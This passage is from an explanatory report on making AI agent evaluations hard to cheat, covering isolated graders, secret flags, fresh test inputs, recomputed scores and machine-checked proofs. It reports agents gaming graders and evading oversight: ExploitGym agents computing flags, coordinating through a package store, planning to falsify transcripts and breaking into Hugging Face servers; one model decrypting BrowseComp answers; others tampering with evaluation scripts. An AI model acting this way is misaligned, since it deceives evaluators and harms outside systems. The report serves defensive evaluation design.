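5. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the type and value of each result, whether right or wrong.
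6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the expected format and stays within fixed size limits.
7. The Oracle compares the values with the expected answers and decides the verdict.

SplitBench assumes that the agent's code has taken over the clean environment, including the adapter. The code can report that every test passed, but the Oracle ignores such reports and checks for the output "ace". The environment has no network connection, so the code can't fetch the answer from elsewhere. If the code hasn't encountered the expression before, the practical way to produce "ace" is to evaluate the expression, as the task requires. This protection is weaker on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, whose tests are public, so an agent may have memorised the answers. Unpublished or randomly generated inputs would avoid this.

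The design closely follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. It doesn't rely on keeping the grading code secret, allows each part only the access it needs, and gives the agent no feedback from the grading. SplitBench also runs each test, or group of related tests, in a new copy of the environment. This stops an attack on a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a single file that works as both Python and C. The original grader runs the file as Python first, so the file's Python code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the right answer.

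The size limits matter because a reply can be an attack. In one early conversion, the Oracle used a number from the reply to decide how much memory to reserve, so a very large number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. SplitBench now limits the Oracle's memory, and a reply that crashes the Oracle counts as a failure. The rules for writing an Oracle also forbid it to calculate an expected answer from a value in the reply, because the agent's code could then invent a value and send results consistent with it.

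An agent also needs a connection to the company that runs its model, and many of these companies offer web search and file storage over the same connection. SplitBench sends this traffic through a relay that by default allows only requests to the model. The relay also holds the access key, so the agent can't use the key for anything else. A separate proxy limits the agent to a list of permitted websites, but it can't control what the agent does on them.

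These protections work only if agents cannot escape their containers. SplitBench uses Docker, whose containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Houlamy and colleagues note that during OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. On Docker, an exploit like that would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up, so evaluators need to keep the kernel up to date or use virtual machines, which give each environment its own kernel.

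### Two related designs

Harbor has developed a lighter form of separation. Its Rewardkit package runs a task's checks on the agent's work and records a score. In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Rewardkit's developers proposed an addition called the Rewardkit Worker, which runs the agent's code under a user account with few privileges. Like SplitBench, the Worker is based on the idea that submitted code shouldn't report its own result. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker.

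The Worker's boundary is weaker, however, because the expected answers stay in the same container as the agent's code. File permissions protect them, so a mistake in the permissions or a flaw in the kernel could expose them. Each task's author also decides whether to use the Worker and which of its results to trust. If the grader accepts a program's own signal that it finished successfully, the program can still fake a pass. A task's test cases also share one container, whereas SplitBench separates them. Still, the Worker is clearly better than running the tests and the agent's code under the same account.

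MirrorCode asks agents to observe how an existing program behaves and rebuild it. It compares the new program's output with the original's outside the containers that run the agent's code. Its tasks suit this arrangement unusually well because success means matching the original's output. In most other benchmarks, the same tests run the code and judge it, so someone has to separate the two steps before the judging can happen outside the containers.

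### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents do that work for all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote a task's grading while keeping the original tests and the conditions they checked. A second agent looked for mistakes and ways to cheat, and the two repeated the process until the second accepted the result. The reviewing agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 tasks they converted, and in 67 of them at least one problem affected security.

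Conversion cost a median of about $10 per task and about $3,000 in total for all 180 tasks. These figures exclude the coordinating agents and some later corrections, but even at several times the price, conversion would be cheap compared with building a new benchmark.

To test whether the converted tasks gave the same verdicts as the originals, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt them under both systems. They then had both graders mark the same work. Across 1,374 comparisons on 175 tasks, the graders agreed 98.7% of the time. They disagreed in 18 cases:

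- In 12 cases, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader used the agent's files, while SplitBench used the official ones.
- In five cases, the original grader was wrong, because it counted tests as passed after they had crashed.
- In the remaining case, the agent's program gave different results from one run to the next.

The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting those as disagreements would lower the figure only to 98.2%. High agreement means the conversions preserved the original criteria, including any weak tests.

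The converting agents also prepared 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, including one that deleted a vulnerable file instead of fixing it, which confirms that those graders were easy to fool. SplitBench accepted none, but the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected all its prepared attacks, so this isn't independent evidence that SplitBench is secure. A separate campaign with new attacks found no flaw in SplitBench's own mechanisms, although many attempts still passed, mostly because the tests were weak.

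The conversions make an exception to the rule against trusting test reports. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, which check that the agent hasn't broken anything that worked before. A task can have thousands of these, and rewriting them all would take a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks accept the original test program's reported results. An agent could therefore add the requested feature, break something else and still pass by forging the regression results. It couldn't pass by forging those results alone, because the Oracle still checks the new feature.

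### Tasks that do not convert

SplitBench could convert 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89. Eight of the 22 failures had little to do with the design. Four tasks were too large, one needed more computing resources than the researchers' machine had, two had official solutions that failed the tasks' own tests, and a safety filter stopped the agent converting the last one.

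The other 14, all from Terminal-Bench, need something SplitBench doesn't support. Five require special privileges or changes to system folders, and two produce work outside any folder SplitBench could sensibly capture. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench can't check because it judges only the output returned from an environment the agent controls, and a slow program can produce the same output as a fast one.

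In the last three tasks, the agent has to leave a program running, such as a server. SplitBench shuts down the agent's environment before it captures any files, so the program is no longer running when grading starts. The shop with the lost database couldn't be graded this way either, because copying its files to a clean machine wouldn't show whether customers could place orders on the original one.

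## Secret values that only the completed task reveals

An evaluator can grade a live system such as the shop by hiding a random value in it, called a canary secret or flag, and checking whether the agent or the repaired system can produce that value. If completing the task is the only practical way to get the value, producing it is good evidence that someone completed the task. The grader only has to compare two values, and doesn't need to run the agent's code or rely on its test results.

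### Flags in hacking contests

The word "flag" comes from capture-the-flag contests, which hackers have held at the DEF CON conference since 1996. In the most common format, the organisers hide a short piece of text on a deliberately insecure server or in a deliberately insecure program, and a team scores by submitting the text. In another format, each team defends its own servers while attacking everyone else's, and the organisers keep planting new flags. Old flags expire, so teams have to break in again to keep scoring.

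DARPA, the US military's research agency, built an automated version for its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the August 2016 final, seven computer systems attacked and defended programs without human help. A system could prove that a program was vulnerable by reading its secret page, a block of 4,096 random bytes that the organisers put at a known address in the program's memory. A program that worked properly did not need to send these bytes to a user. When a system submitted such an attack, the organisers ran it against a copy of the program with a new random page. The attack succeeded if it returned any four consecutive bytes from that page.

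Everyone knew where the page was and how the scoring worked, but not what the page contained. Competitors also had to submit an attack before the organisers drew the bytes it would have to find, so an attack couldn't contain a copied answer. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, but the page holds 4,093 overlapping runs of four bytes, so a random guess would match one of them about once in a million tries. Those odds are low enough for a contest that gives each attack a handful of tries, but too high for an agent that can keep guessing for hours.

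### Canary strings and decoys

A canary string marks benchmark text so that AI developers can keep it out of their training data. It does not show whether an agent completed a task. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, put a random identifier in its files and asked developers to discard any document that contained it. A model that can recite the identifier has probably trained on some of those files. The string is public by design, and it helps keep the questions out of training data only if developers filter for it and people who copy the questions also copy the string.

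A decoy secret is a value that only a cheater should find, such as a false flag in a folder that the task gives no reason to open. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed a similar trick for passwords in 2013. A website would store several false passwords, called honeywords, beside each user's real one, and a login with a honeyword would reveal that someone had stolen the password file. Submitting a decoy reveals that an agent cheated, but a cheater can avoid detection by recognising the decoy or cheating in another way. Evaluators need to put decoys where an honest agent wouldn't come across them, or they will fail agents for being thorough.

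### Four conditions

A flag is good evidence only if it is unpredictable, newly generated for each run, obtainable only by completing the task, and useless in any other run.

A flag is unpredictable if the agent can't work it out from anything it can see or look up. The hidden labels in MLE-bench failed this condition because anyone could repeat the split that produced them.

A fresh flag is one the evaluator generates for a single run. Cybench reuses past contest challenges whose solutions are online, so an agent with a search engine may not need to attack anything.

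The third condition, that the agent can reach the flag only by doing the task, is the hardest to establish. Even a random flag can leak, so the evaluator has to think of every other place where it might appear, including configuration files, logs, backups and the command that starts the target. CAISI left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and o1-preview restarted its broken target with a command that printed the flag.

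A flag is useless to another run if the grader accepts it only from the run it was generated for. Changing the flag regularly doesn't guarantee this. If an evaluator generates a new flag every morning and uses it in 50 parallel runs, nobody can look it up online, but an agent that captures it can pass it to the other 49. Human contestants have shared flags too. In 2014, picoCTF, a contest for school students, gave teams different flags for some problems, which let the organisers spot teams that submitted another team's flag.

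Even a flag that meets all four conditions shows only that the value got out of where it was hidden. If several agents can reach the same environment, the flag doesn't show which of them got it out.

### The chance of guessing

The chance of a correct guess is at most the number of tries divided by the number of equally likely values. A secret of b random bits has 2^b possible values, so with g tries

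P(guess) ≤ g / 2^b

An agent that makes a million guesses at a 128-bit secret has at most about a 3 × 10^-33 chance of success, which an evaluator can treat as zero. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options is a secret of only two bits, so one random guess succeeds 25% of the time, and an agent allowed four guesses can guarantee success by trying each option.

By the same formula, the secret must have at least log2(g/p) bits to keep the chance of a correct guess in g tries at or below p. For a million tries and a chance of one in a billion, that is 50 bits, or 13 hexadecimal characters. There is little reason to use the minimum, though, since a longer flag has no downside.

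How hard a secret is to guess depends on how many values it could have taken, which can be far fewer than its length suggests. Suppose a program produces a flag of 32 hexadecimal characters, but starts its random-number generator from the time of day in seconds. The flag looks like a 128-bit secret, but only 86,400 flags are possible, and an agent that knows the program can generate all of them. If the agent also knows the starting value, it needs only one try.

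The formula assumes that a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. A grader that reports how many leading characters were correct lets the agent find the secret one character at a time. The agent then needs at most 16 tries for each of the 32 characters, or 512 in total.

### A planted order in the shop

In the task about the shop with the lost database, the evaluator could add an order with a random 128-bit code in its delivery note before making the backup. The evaluator would then keep a copy of the code on the grading machine, wipe the database and start the agent on the repair.

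The code's value as evidence depends on how the grader gets it. If the agent reports it in the status file, the code proves only that the agent read the backup, because the agent can search the backup for the delivery note without restoring any orders. If the grader instead requests the order from the ordering service over the network, as a customer would, a correct code shows that whatever answers at the service's address can read the backed-up order. An agent can then no longer pass by writing "running" and 10,000. But because it has administrator rights on the machine, it could still pass by running a fake service that looks up orders in the backup file.

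Recovering one order is also very weak evidence that the agent recovered the rest. The evaluator can plant codes in m orders chosen at random. If the agent restores a fraction f of the orders without knowing which ones matter, its chance of restoring all the planted ones is about f^m. An agent that restored 90% of the orders would pass a check of 20 planted orders about 12% of the time and a check of 50 about 0.5% of the time. This works only if the planted orders look like the others. If every order has a random reference number, the evaluator can keep a private list of some of those numbers and check them later.

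To check for the missing customers, the evaluator can plant one code in the customers table and another in the payments table, then request an order page that combines data from both with the orders table. An agent that restored only the orders table would fail. The codes test whether the shop can read old data, but not whether it can sell anything new.

### ExploitGym's published design

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the vulnerability. It has to turn the input into an attack that runs code without permission on a separate target machine, which holds a flag that ordinary users cannot reach.

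In the published design, an agent must capture the flag and also use the vulnerability named in the task. An AI judge checks the second condition by examining the agent's transcript and files. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those attempts counted as successes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 226 and 157. In most of the rejected attempts that the researchers inspected, the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby and attacked that instead. The flags correctly showed that these agents had broken in, but couldn't show which vulnerability they had used.

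To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled a sample of successful attempts by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 attempts that they could classify, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The sample came from normal runs of the benchmark, so this high agreement doesn't show how well a judge would perform if an agent had falsified its transcript.

### How agents computed the flags

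OpenAI ran ExploitGym in July 2026 without the judge, and agents could compute the flags. The case is well documented because OpenAI published a technical report and let Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, study about 1,300 transcripts.

The flags came from a keyed hash, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a string that looks random. Anyone who has both the key and the message can compute the string, and without the key it is infeasible to predict. In ExploitGym the message was information about the task and the key was a configurable seed:

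flag = keyed hash(seed, task information)

This design is convenient because the grader can recompute a flag whenever it needs one, and it is secure if the seed is secret. But the seed still had its default value, and the recipe was public.

OpenAI started the runs on 7 July, with at least tens of thousands of agents. Most of the agents later involved in the incident used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store. On 8 July, agents discovered they could leave each other messages in the store. Within hours, one of them suggested that the flags came from a keyed hash with the default seed. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target, and the flag matched the computed one. The agents could now compute the flag for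 any of their tasks.

Many of the agents had no honest way to get a correct answer. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, meaning that nobody can turn the specified vulnerability into a working attack. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. The 22% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the higher estimate, because without a judge, a model can get a correct answer to an impossible task by attacking a different vulnerability.

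An agent could have passed by submitting its computed flag, but the agents on the message board didn't know that. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a judge would check how they got the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its computed flag, because they expected the judge to find the flag in the transcript and fail the attempt. So they looked for ways to make a capture look legitimate. Some worked on replacing their targets with versions that were easier to attack, and some tried to falsify the records of their own work.

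In their search for information about the scorer, agents attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. They got onto the internet through a flaw in the package store, found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online, and used them to get further in. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

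The two reports disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and the two aims are often hard to tell apart.

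### What better flags would have changed

The default seed broke the condition that a flag must be unpredictable and undermined the other three. Because the flag depended only on a fixed seed and information about the task, it wasn't fresh, and a flag computed for one run would work in another run of the same task. Agents could also get the flag without attacking the target.

Either of two fixes would have taken almost no effort. The obvious one is to generate 128 random bits for each run, put them on the target and give the grader the only other copy. The other, for evaluators who prefer to recompute flags, is to keep the keyed hash but use a secret random key that never enters the agent's environment and include a unique run number in the message.

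A stronger flag probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already ruled out submitting their computed flags, and the ones with impossible tasks would still have had a motive to find another way to pass. Removing the impossible tasks would have addressed that motive more directly, although evaluators can't always identify such tasks in advance. A stronger flag also wouldn't have helped if the agents had managed to swap their targets, because an agent can capture a genuine flag by attacking an easier program. The evaluator therefore has to protect the target as well as the secret.

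Running the judge would have restored the check that the published design relied on. But the agents expected a judge and were working on ways to fool it, so its verdicts would have been only as reliable as the transcripts it read.

Wijk and colleagues did not establish how many agents eventually submitted a computed flag, and many of the runs ended abruptly on 12 July, so the case doesn't provide a rate of false passes. It does show that even a random-looking flag on a well-protected machine can be worthless as proof that an agent completed the task.

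### Answers encrypted with a published password

BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, had a similar weakness. Agents need internet access to answer the questions. OpenAI published the answers in encrypted form to keep them out of search results and training data. But the password is the benchmark's canary string, which is in the same file as the encrypted answers, and the decryption code is public.

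*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 searched for a long time without success and began to suspect that each came from a benchmark. In both cases, the model identified the benchmark, found the code, wrote its own version of the decryption program, located a usable copy of the dataset and read the answer.

Two questions out of 1,266 can change a score by at most 0.16 percentage points. The encryption also kept models from finding the answers by accident, as intended, but it could not stop an agent that tried to decrypt them. In both BrowseComp and ExploitGym, a strong cryptographic function protected the secret, but the key was available to anyone. Unlike ExploitGym's evaluators, BrowseComp's can't fix the problem by drawing new values for each run, because the answers are facts about the world. They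 have to keep the answers private or block the sites that carry them.

### Flags that agents can look up

The security company Dreadnode tested how much a simple instruction not to cheat helps when flags are already public. Kouremetis ran 22 models with web search on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Each model attempted each task once under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 traces. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every trace for cheating, and a person resolved their disagreements.

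One version of the instructions didn't mention cheating. The standard version told agents to exploit the actual vulnerability, and not to search for the solution online or read the flag from files and settings. The severe version also said the evaluation was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instructions | Tasks on which agents tried to cheat | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks passed without cheating |
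|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The standard row leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which stopped without making valid attempts.

Without a warning, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once by the study's definition. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19, eight of them without cheating. With the severe instructions, Opus 4.8 passed 14 tasks and didn't cheat on any.

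Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of passes, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, which was a share of all logs. Kouremetis also counted a web search as cheating if it named the challenge or the contest, even if the agent found nothing useful, so some of the 78 passes may have been earned. The agents in that group hadn't been told not to search. The 37.1% is best read as the share of passes that an evaluator couldn't rely on.

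Agents given the severe warning had 67 fewer passes with cheating and 42 more clean passes than unwarned agents, so agents could probably have honestly solved many of the tasks on which they cheated. Results for single models are less reliable, because a model's result on a task changed between conditions 18.9% of the time even when neither run involved cheating. Kouremetis advises against drawing conclusions from differences of four tasks or fewer.

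The instructions worked much better against web searches than against other cheating. Cases involving a web search fell from 161 to 25 under the severe instructions, while cases of agents looking for flags or grading files in their own sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't done this before began to do it. In seven cases under the severe instructions, an agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

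OpenAI also found that instructions can matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products. The harness changed too, so the instructions may not account for the whole drop.

A warning is worth including because it takes almost no effort and seems to do no harm. But it only changes how often agents look for a flag to copy. They can still find one, so a score that relies on a warning still depends on the agent's restraint. Replacing Cybench's flags would stop agents from copying them, but an agent could still capture a new flag by following a published solution, so old challenges also need restrictions on web access.

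### Fresh flags with an audit

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines new flags with such restrictions. Its 100 tasks use vulnerabilities from 53 open-source projects. An agent gets two compiled versions of a program, from before and after a security fix, without the source code or a description of the vulnerability. It must attack a copy of the older version running in a separate container.

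Each task instance has its own random flag in the container. The program under attack runs as an ordinary user who can't read the flag, but a helper program at a random location reveals it to an agent that manages to run commands in the container. The grader compares the agent's answer only with that instance's flag. A proxy limits the agent's internet access to AI models and official software repositories, so it can't search for a description of the attack.

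CyberBinGym also requires more than a correct flag. The researchers read the transcripts by hand to see how the agent got the flag, and reject attempts that took it directly from the environment or used a command-running feature the program already had. Such a feature would let an agent get a genuine, fresh flag without exploiting any vulnerability.

OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 captured the flag legitimately on 20 tasks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 on six, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 on none. Wijayadi and colleagues found that in 17 of these 26 successes, the security fix led the agent to the vulnerability it exploited. In seven, the fix influenced the search without identifying that vulnerability, and in two the connection was unclear. CyberBinGym accepts all 26 because it requires only a real attack on the program. ExploitGym's judge would reject an attack that used anything except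 the vulnerability named in the task. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a captured flag should be evidence of before they decide what to audit.

How much work an audit takes depends on the number of attempts to check. A few people can read 26 transcripts, even long ones. OpenAI's July evaluation had at least tens of thousands of agents, and many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined ran to millions of tokens. The researchers therefore had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they took some time to notice.

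## Fresh inputs and checkable proofs

A captured flag is indirect evidence, so someone may still have to find out how the agent got it. Some tasks produce something the grader can test directly, such as a function, a trained model or a mathematical proof, so the evaluator doesn't need to plant a secret.

### Challenge and response

Many login systems work by challenge and response. The server sends a random number, and the user's device replies with a value that it can compute only if it holds the right key. An old reply can't be reused, because the next number will be different. In an evaluation, the challenge is a set of inputs and the response is the output that the agent's code produces from them.

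Suppose the agent has to write a function that works out the delivery date of a shop's orders. The grading could go like this:

1. The agent writes the function and stops. The harness shuts down the agent's environment and keeps the code.
2. The grader draws random orders from a seed that the agent never sees, as SplitBench does.
3. A clean environment runs the function on those orders and returns the dates.
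4. The grader, on another machine, works out the dates with its own program and compares them.

The agent can't look up the answers, because the questions are chosen after it finishes working. It could fairly easily guess one delivery date, but not 50 in a row. For some tasks, the grader doesn't need its own answers. If the agent has to write a program that splits numbers into prime factors, the grader can check that the factors are prime and that their product is the original number.

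Answers can still leak during grading. On KernelBench, a submission could return the reference program's output left over in memory. *Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model on KernelBench tasks, describes the simple fix of running the submitted program before the reference program.

If the grader runs the code several times, each run needs its own inputs. On *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark of programs for graphics processors, 67 submissions (1.6%) saved their correct outputs during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed runs. New inputs for the timed runs would make the saved outputs wrong, and the grader could detect this by checking the outputs of those runs too.

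Correct responses show that the code works, but not who wrote it. An agent that downloads a working function will pass, so an evaluator who wants to measure programming skill still has to restrict web access.

### How many tests are enough

If the agent's function is right on a fraction p of the inputs that the grader might draw, it passes n independent random tests with probability

P(pass) = p^n

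As with the orders planted in the shop's backup, a function that is right on 90% of orders has about a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests, and about a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 if there are 50. Since a program generates the tests, there is rarely a good reason to stop at 20.

Random tests are much worse at finding rare failures. Say the function gets the date wrong only for orders placed on 29 February. A random date falls on that day about once in 1,461 draws, so the function passes all 50 tests about 97% of the time. The grader would need about 4,400 tests to bring that down to 5%. It could instead include an order from 29 February in every set of tests.

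How often a failure occurs also has little to do with how much it matters. No shop would accept a payment function that charges a customer twice when the connection drops at the wrong moment, even if this happened only once in 100,000 orders. Evaluators therefore need targeted tests for the failures they can foresee and random tests for the rest. An agent may well anticipate the targeted tests, but if they vary enough, the easiest way to pass them is to handle those cases properly.

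For a few problems, random tests can reliably catch even the rarest error. Rūsiņš Freivalds found one for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. The checker multiplies the matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, rather than repeating the whole multiplication. If even one entry of the agent's answer is wrong, each check detects the error at least half the time, so the chance of missing it in 20 checks is at most about one in a million.

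The fraction p also depends on which inputs the grader draws. KernelBench filled its test inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is to compute ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by GPT-5.5 that recognised the dimensions of the test input and returned the input unchanged. That is always correct for positive numbers, so p was 1 and more tests of the same kind would not have caught it. The grader recorded a 374-fold speed-up for the program.

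Testing the program on inputs of other sizes wouldn't have helped either, because it computed ReLU properly at those sizes. Zhang and colleagues kept the size and changed the values, running each program on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed most of the failures. These tests changed the results on at least 11.6% of the benchmark's 250 problems, though some of the failures were probably numerical errors rather than cheating. The four sets of inputs are fixed, so a future model could prepare for them.

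An agent can less easily prepare for tests that someone writes after reading its code. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of KernelBench submissions and write a test for each flaw. They then checked the tests by hand. When they ran these tests on a full set of submissions, they found that the original grader had overestimated the rate of correct programs by 31%.

### Recomputing a reported result

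When an agent's job is to train a model, the fresh inputs are held-out data, meaning examples the agent couldn't use in training. The agent usually measures its model's accuracy with a script in its own workspace and reports the result. A careful grader ignores that number and computes the accuracy itself by running the model on the held-out data with a clean copy of the script.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how much difference this makes. Their agents had to improve models that assess credit risk, classify images or judge the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit every file in the workspace, including the evaluation script. In one set of runs, scripted attackers tried both to falsify the score and to read the test data during training:

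| Protection | Falsifying the score | Reading test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Score recomputed with clean code | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Test data blocked during training | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

The results were the same in all 120 runs for each model and level of protection. Recomputing the score is therefore not enough if the agent can train on the test data, because the trained model really scores well on that data.

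In another set of runs, agents were told only to improve the score. They tampered with the evaluation in half of the runs but never tried to read the test data. All of this tampering succeeded without recomputation, and none succeeded with it. Recomputation made these runs about 25–31% longer, but added only about 2% when the agent left the files alone, so it is worth the extra time.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. Atinafu and Cohen used TinyLlama and a small Qwen model, both far weaker than today's leading models, and counted any edit to the evaluation script as attempted tampering. They also pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, so one design could have edited the script every time and the other never.

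Agents do not always leave test data alone. *Chasing the Public Score* describes an experiment in which users repeatedly pressed an agent to raise its score on a file whose correct labels were in the workspace. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds. The held-out data should stay on another machine, especially because the file monitoring that Atinafu and Cohen used can miss reads by programs that the training script starts.

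Reported and recomputed scores can differ without tampering. They differed in 11 of 240 control runs in which the agent had changed nothing and the evaluation script was unprotected. The grader can use the recomputed score without determining why the reported one was different.

### Scores that are too good

An evaluator can also design tests so that cheating shows up in the score. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, presents CapCode, a framework for building coding datasets with randomised tests that keep the best score achievable without cheating below one. An honest agent is very unlikely to score well above this cap, so such a score is statistical evidence of cheating.

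Suppose each of 40 tasks leaves one detail open, such as which of two equally priced products to list first, and the grader tosses a coin for each task to decide which version the hidden tests will accept. Even a perfect programmer would pass only half of the tasks on average, so the cap is 0.5. An honest agent has at most about a 1 in 900 chance of passing 30 or more tasks, and less than a one in a trillion chance of passing all 40. An agent that reads the hidden tests or forges their results could easily pass all 40.

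This method can detect a leak or forgery that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't depend on how the agent cheated. But it can't show which passes were false, and it misses cheating that leaves the score under the cap. In the example, an agent that can honestly solve 16 of the 40 tasks would pass about eight. If it cheated on eight more, it would pass 16, or 40%, which looks ordinary. A cap is most useful for catching an exploit that works on every task, like the conftest.py file on SWE-bench.

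The randomness also adds noise to honest scores. Even so, the paper reports that CapCode detected cheating on several datasets while preserving the ranking of models by performance. The paper also introduces CapReward, a training reward that discourages models from exceeding the cap, and reports that it reduced cheating.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof can establish that a program is right on every input, which passing random tests can't do. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its proof checker, called the kernel, verifies that each step follows from the definitions and axioms (assumptions accepted without proof).

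This makes proof the strongest kind of success criterion for tasks that allow it. The grader needs no hidden data, and the agent can know exactly how the checking works, because it can pass only by producing a valid proof. AI companies already rely on such proofs. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that a model had solved ten open problems in mathematics, each solution came with a Lean certificate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

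Lean's everyday check guards against mistakes more than cheating. The editor puts blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the marks appear even if the proof relies on an earlier result proved only with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An agent can also add an axiom that assumes what it has to prove. A command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on exposes both tricks.

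A harder problem is that a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. The agent's code then runs alongside the checker, as submitted code did in the contests and benchmarks where it took over the grader. Lean can also show check marks beside an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside the kernel that made Lean 4.33.1 show them beside a nonsensical proof.

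False passes of this kind have already appeared in published results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that let older versions of Lean report success without a proper kernel check.

### Rechecking an untrusted proof

For proofs that may be malicious, which it takes to include unreviewed AI-generated ones, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called Comparator. As *Comparator* explains, the tool judges the agent's file against one that the evaluator wrote:

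1. The evaluator writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. The agent submits a solution file with the same theorem and its proof.
3. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the contents as data.
4. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on. This stops the agent from making the theorem easier by changing what a symbol means.
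5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the evaluator allows.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the evaluator wants, through other checkers that different people have written.

This is the same separation that SplitBench uses for ordinary code, except that here the data leaving the sandbox is a complete proof.

*SafeVerify* is a similar tool that takes two compiled Lean files. It compares their statements, rechecks the proof with the kernel and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. However, it doesn't protect against code that runs during compilation, so the evaluator has to compile the agent's file in a sandbox first. By default, it rechecks only the submitted file, not the libraries that file imports. Comparator is the safer choice against a capable agent.

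Both tools depend on the kernel, which can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple sequence of whole numbers always reaches 1. The proof was false and exploited a kernel bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported to them on 28 July (dates from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the bug was exploitable even through Comparator.

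An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The next main release of Lean fixed another bug that could fool Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) records.

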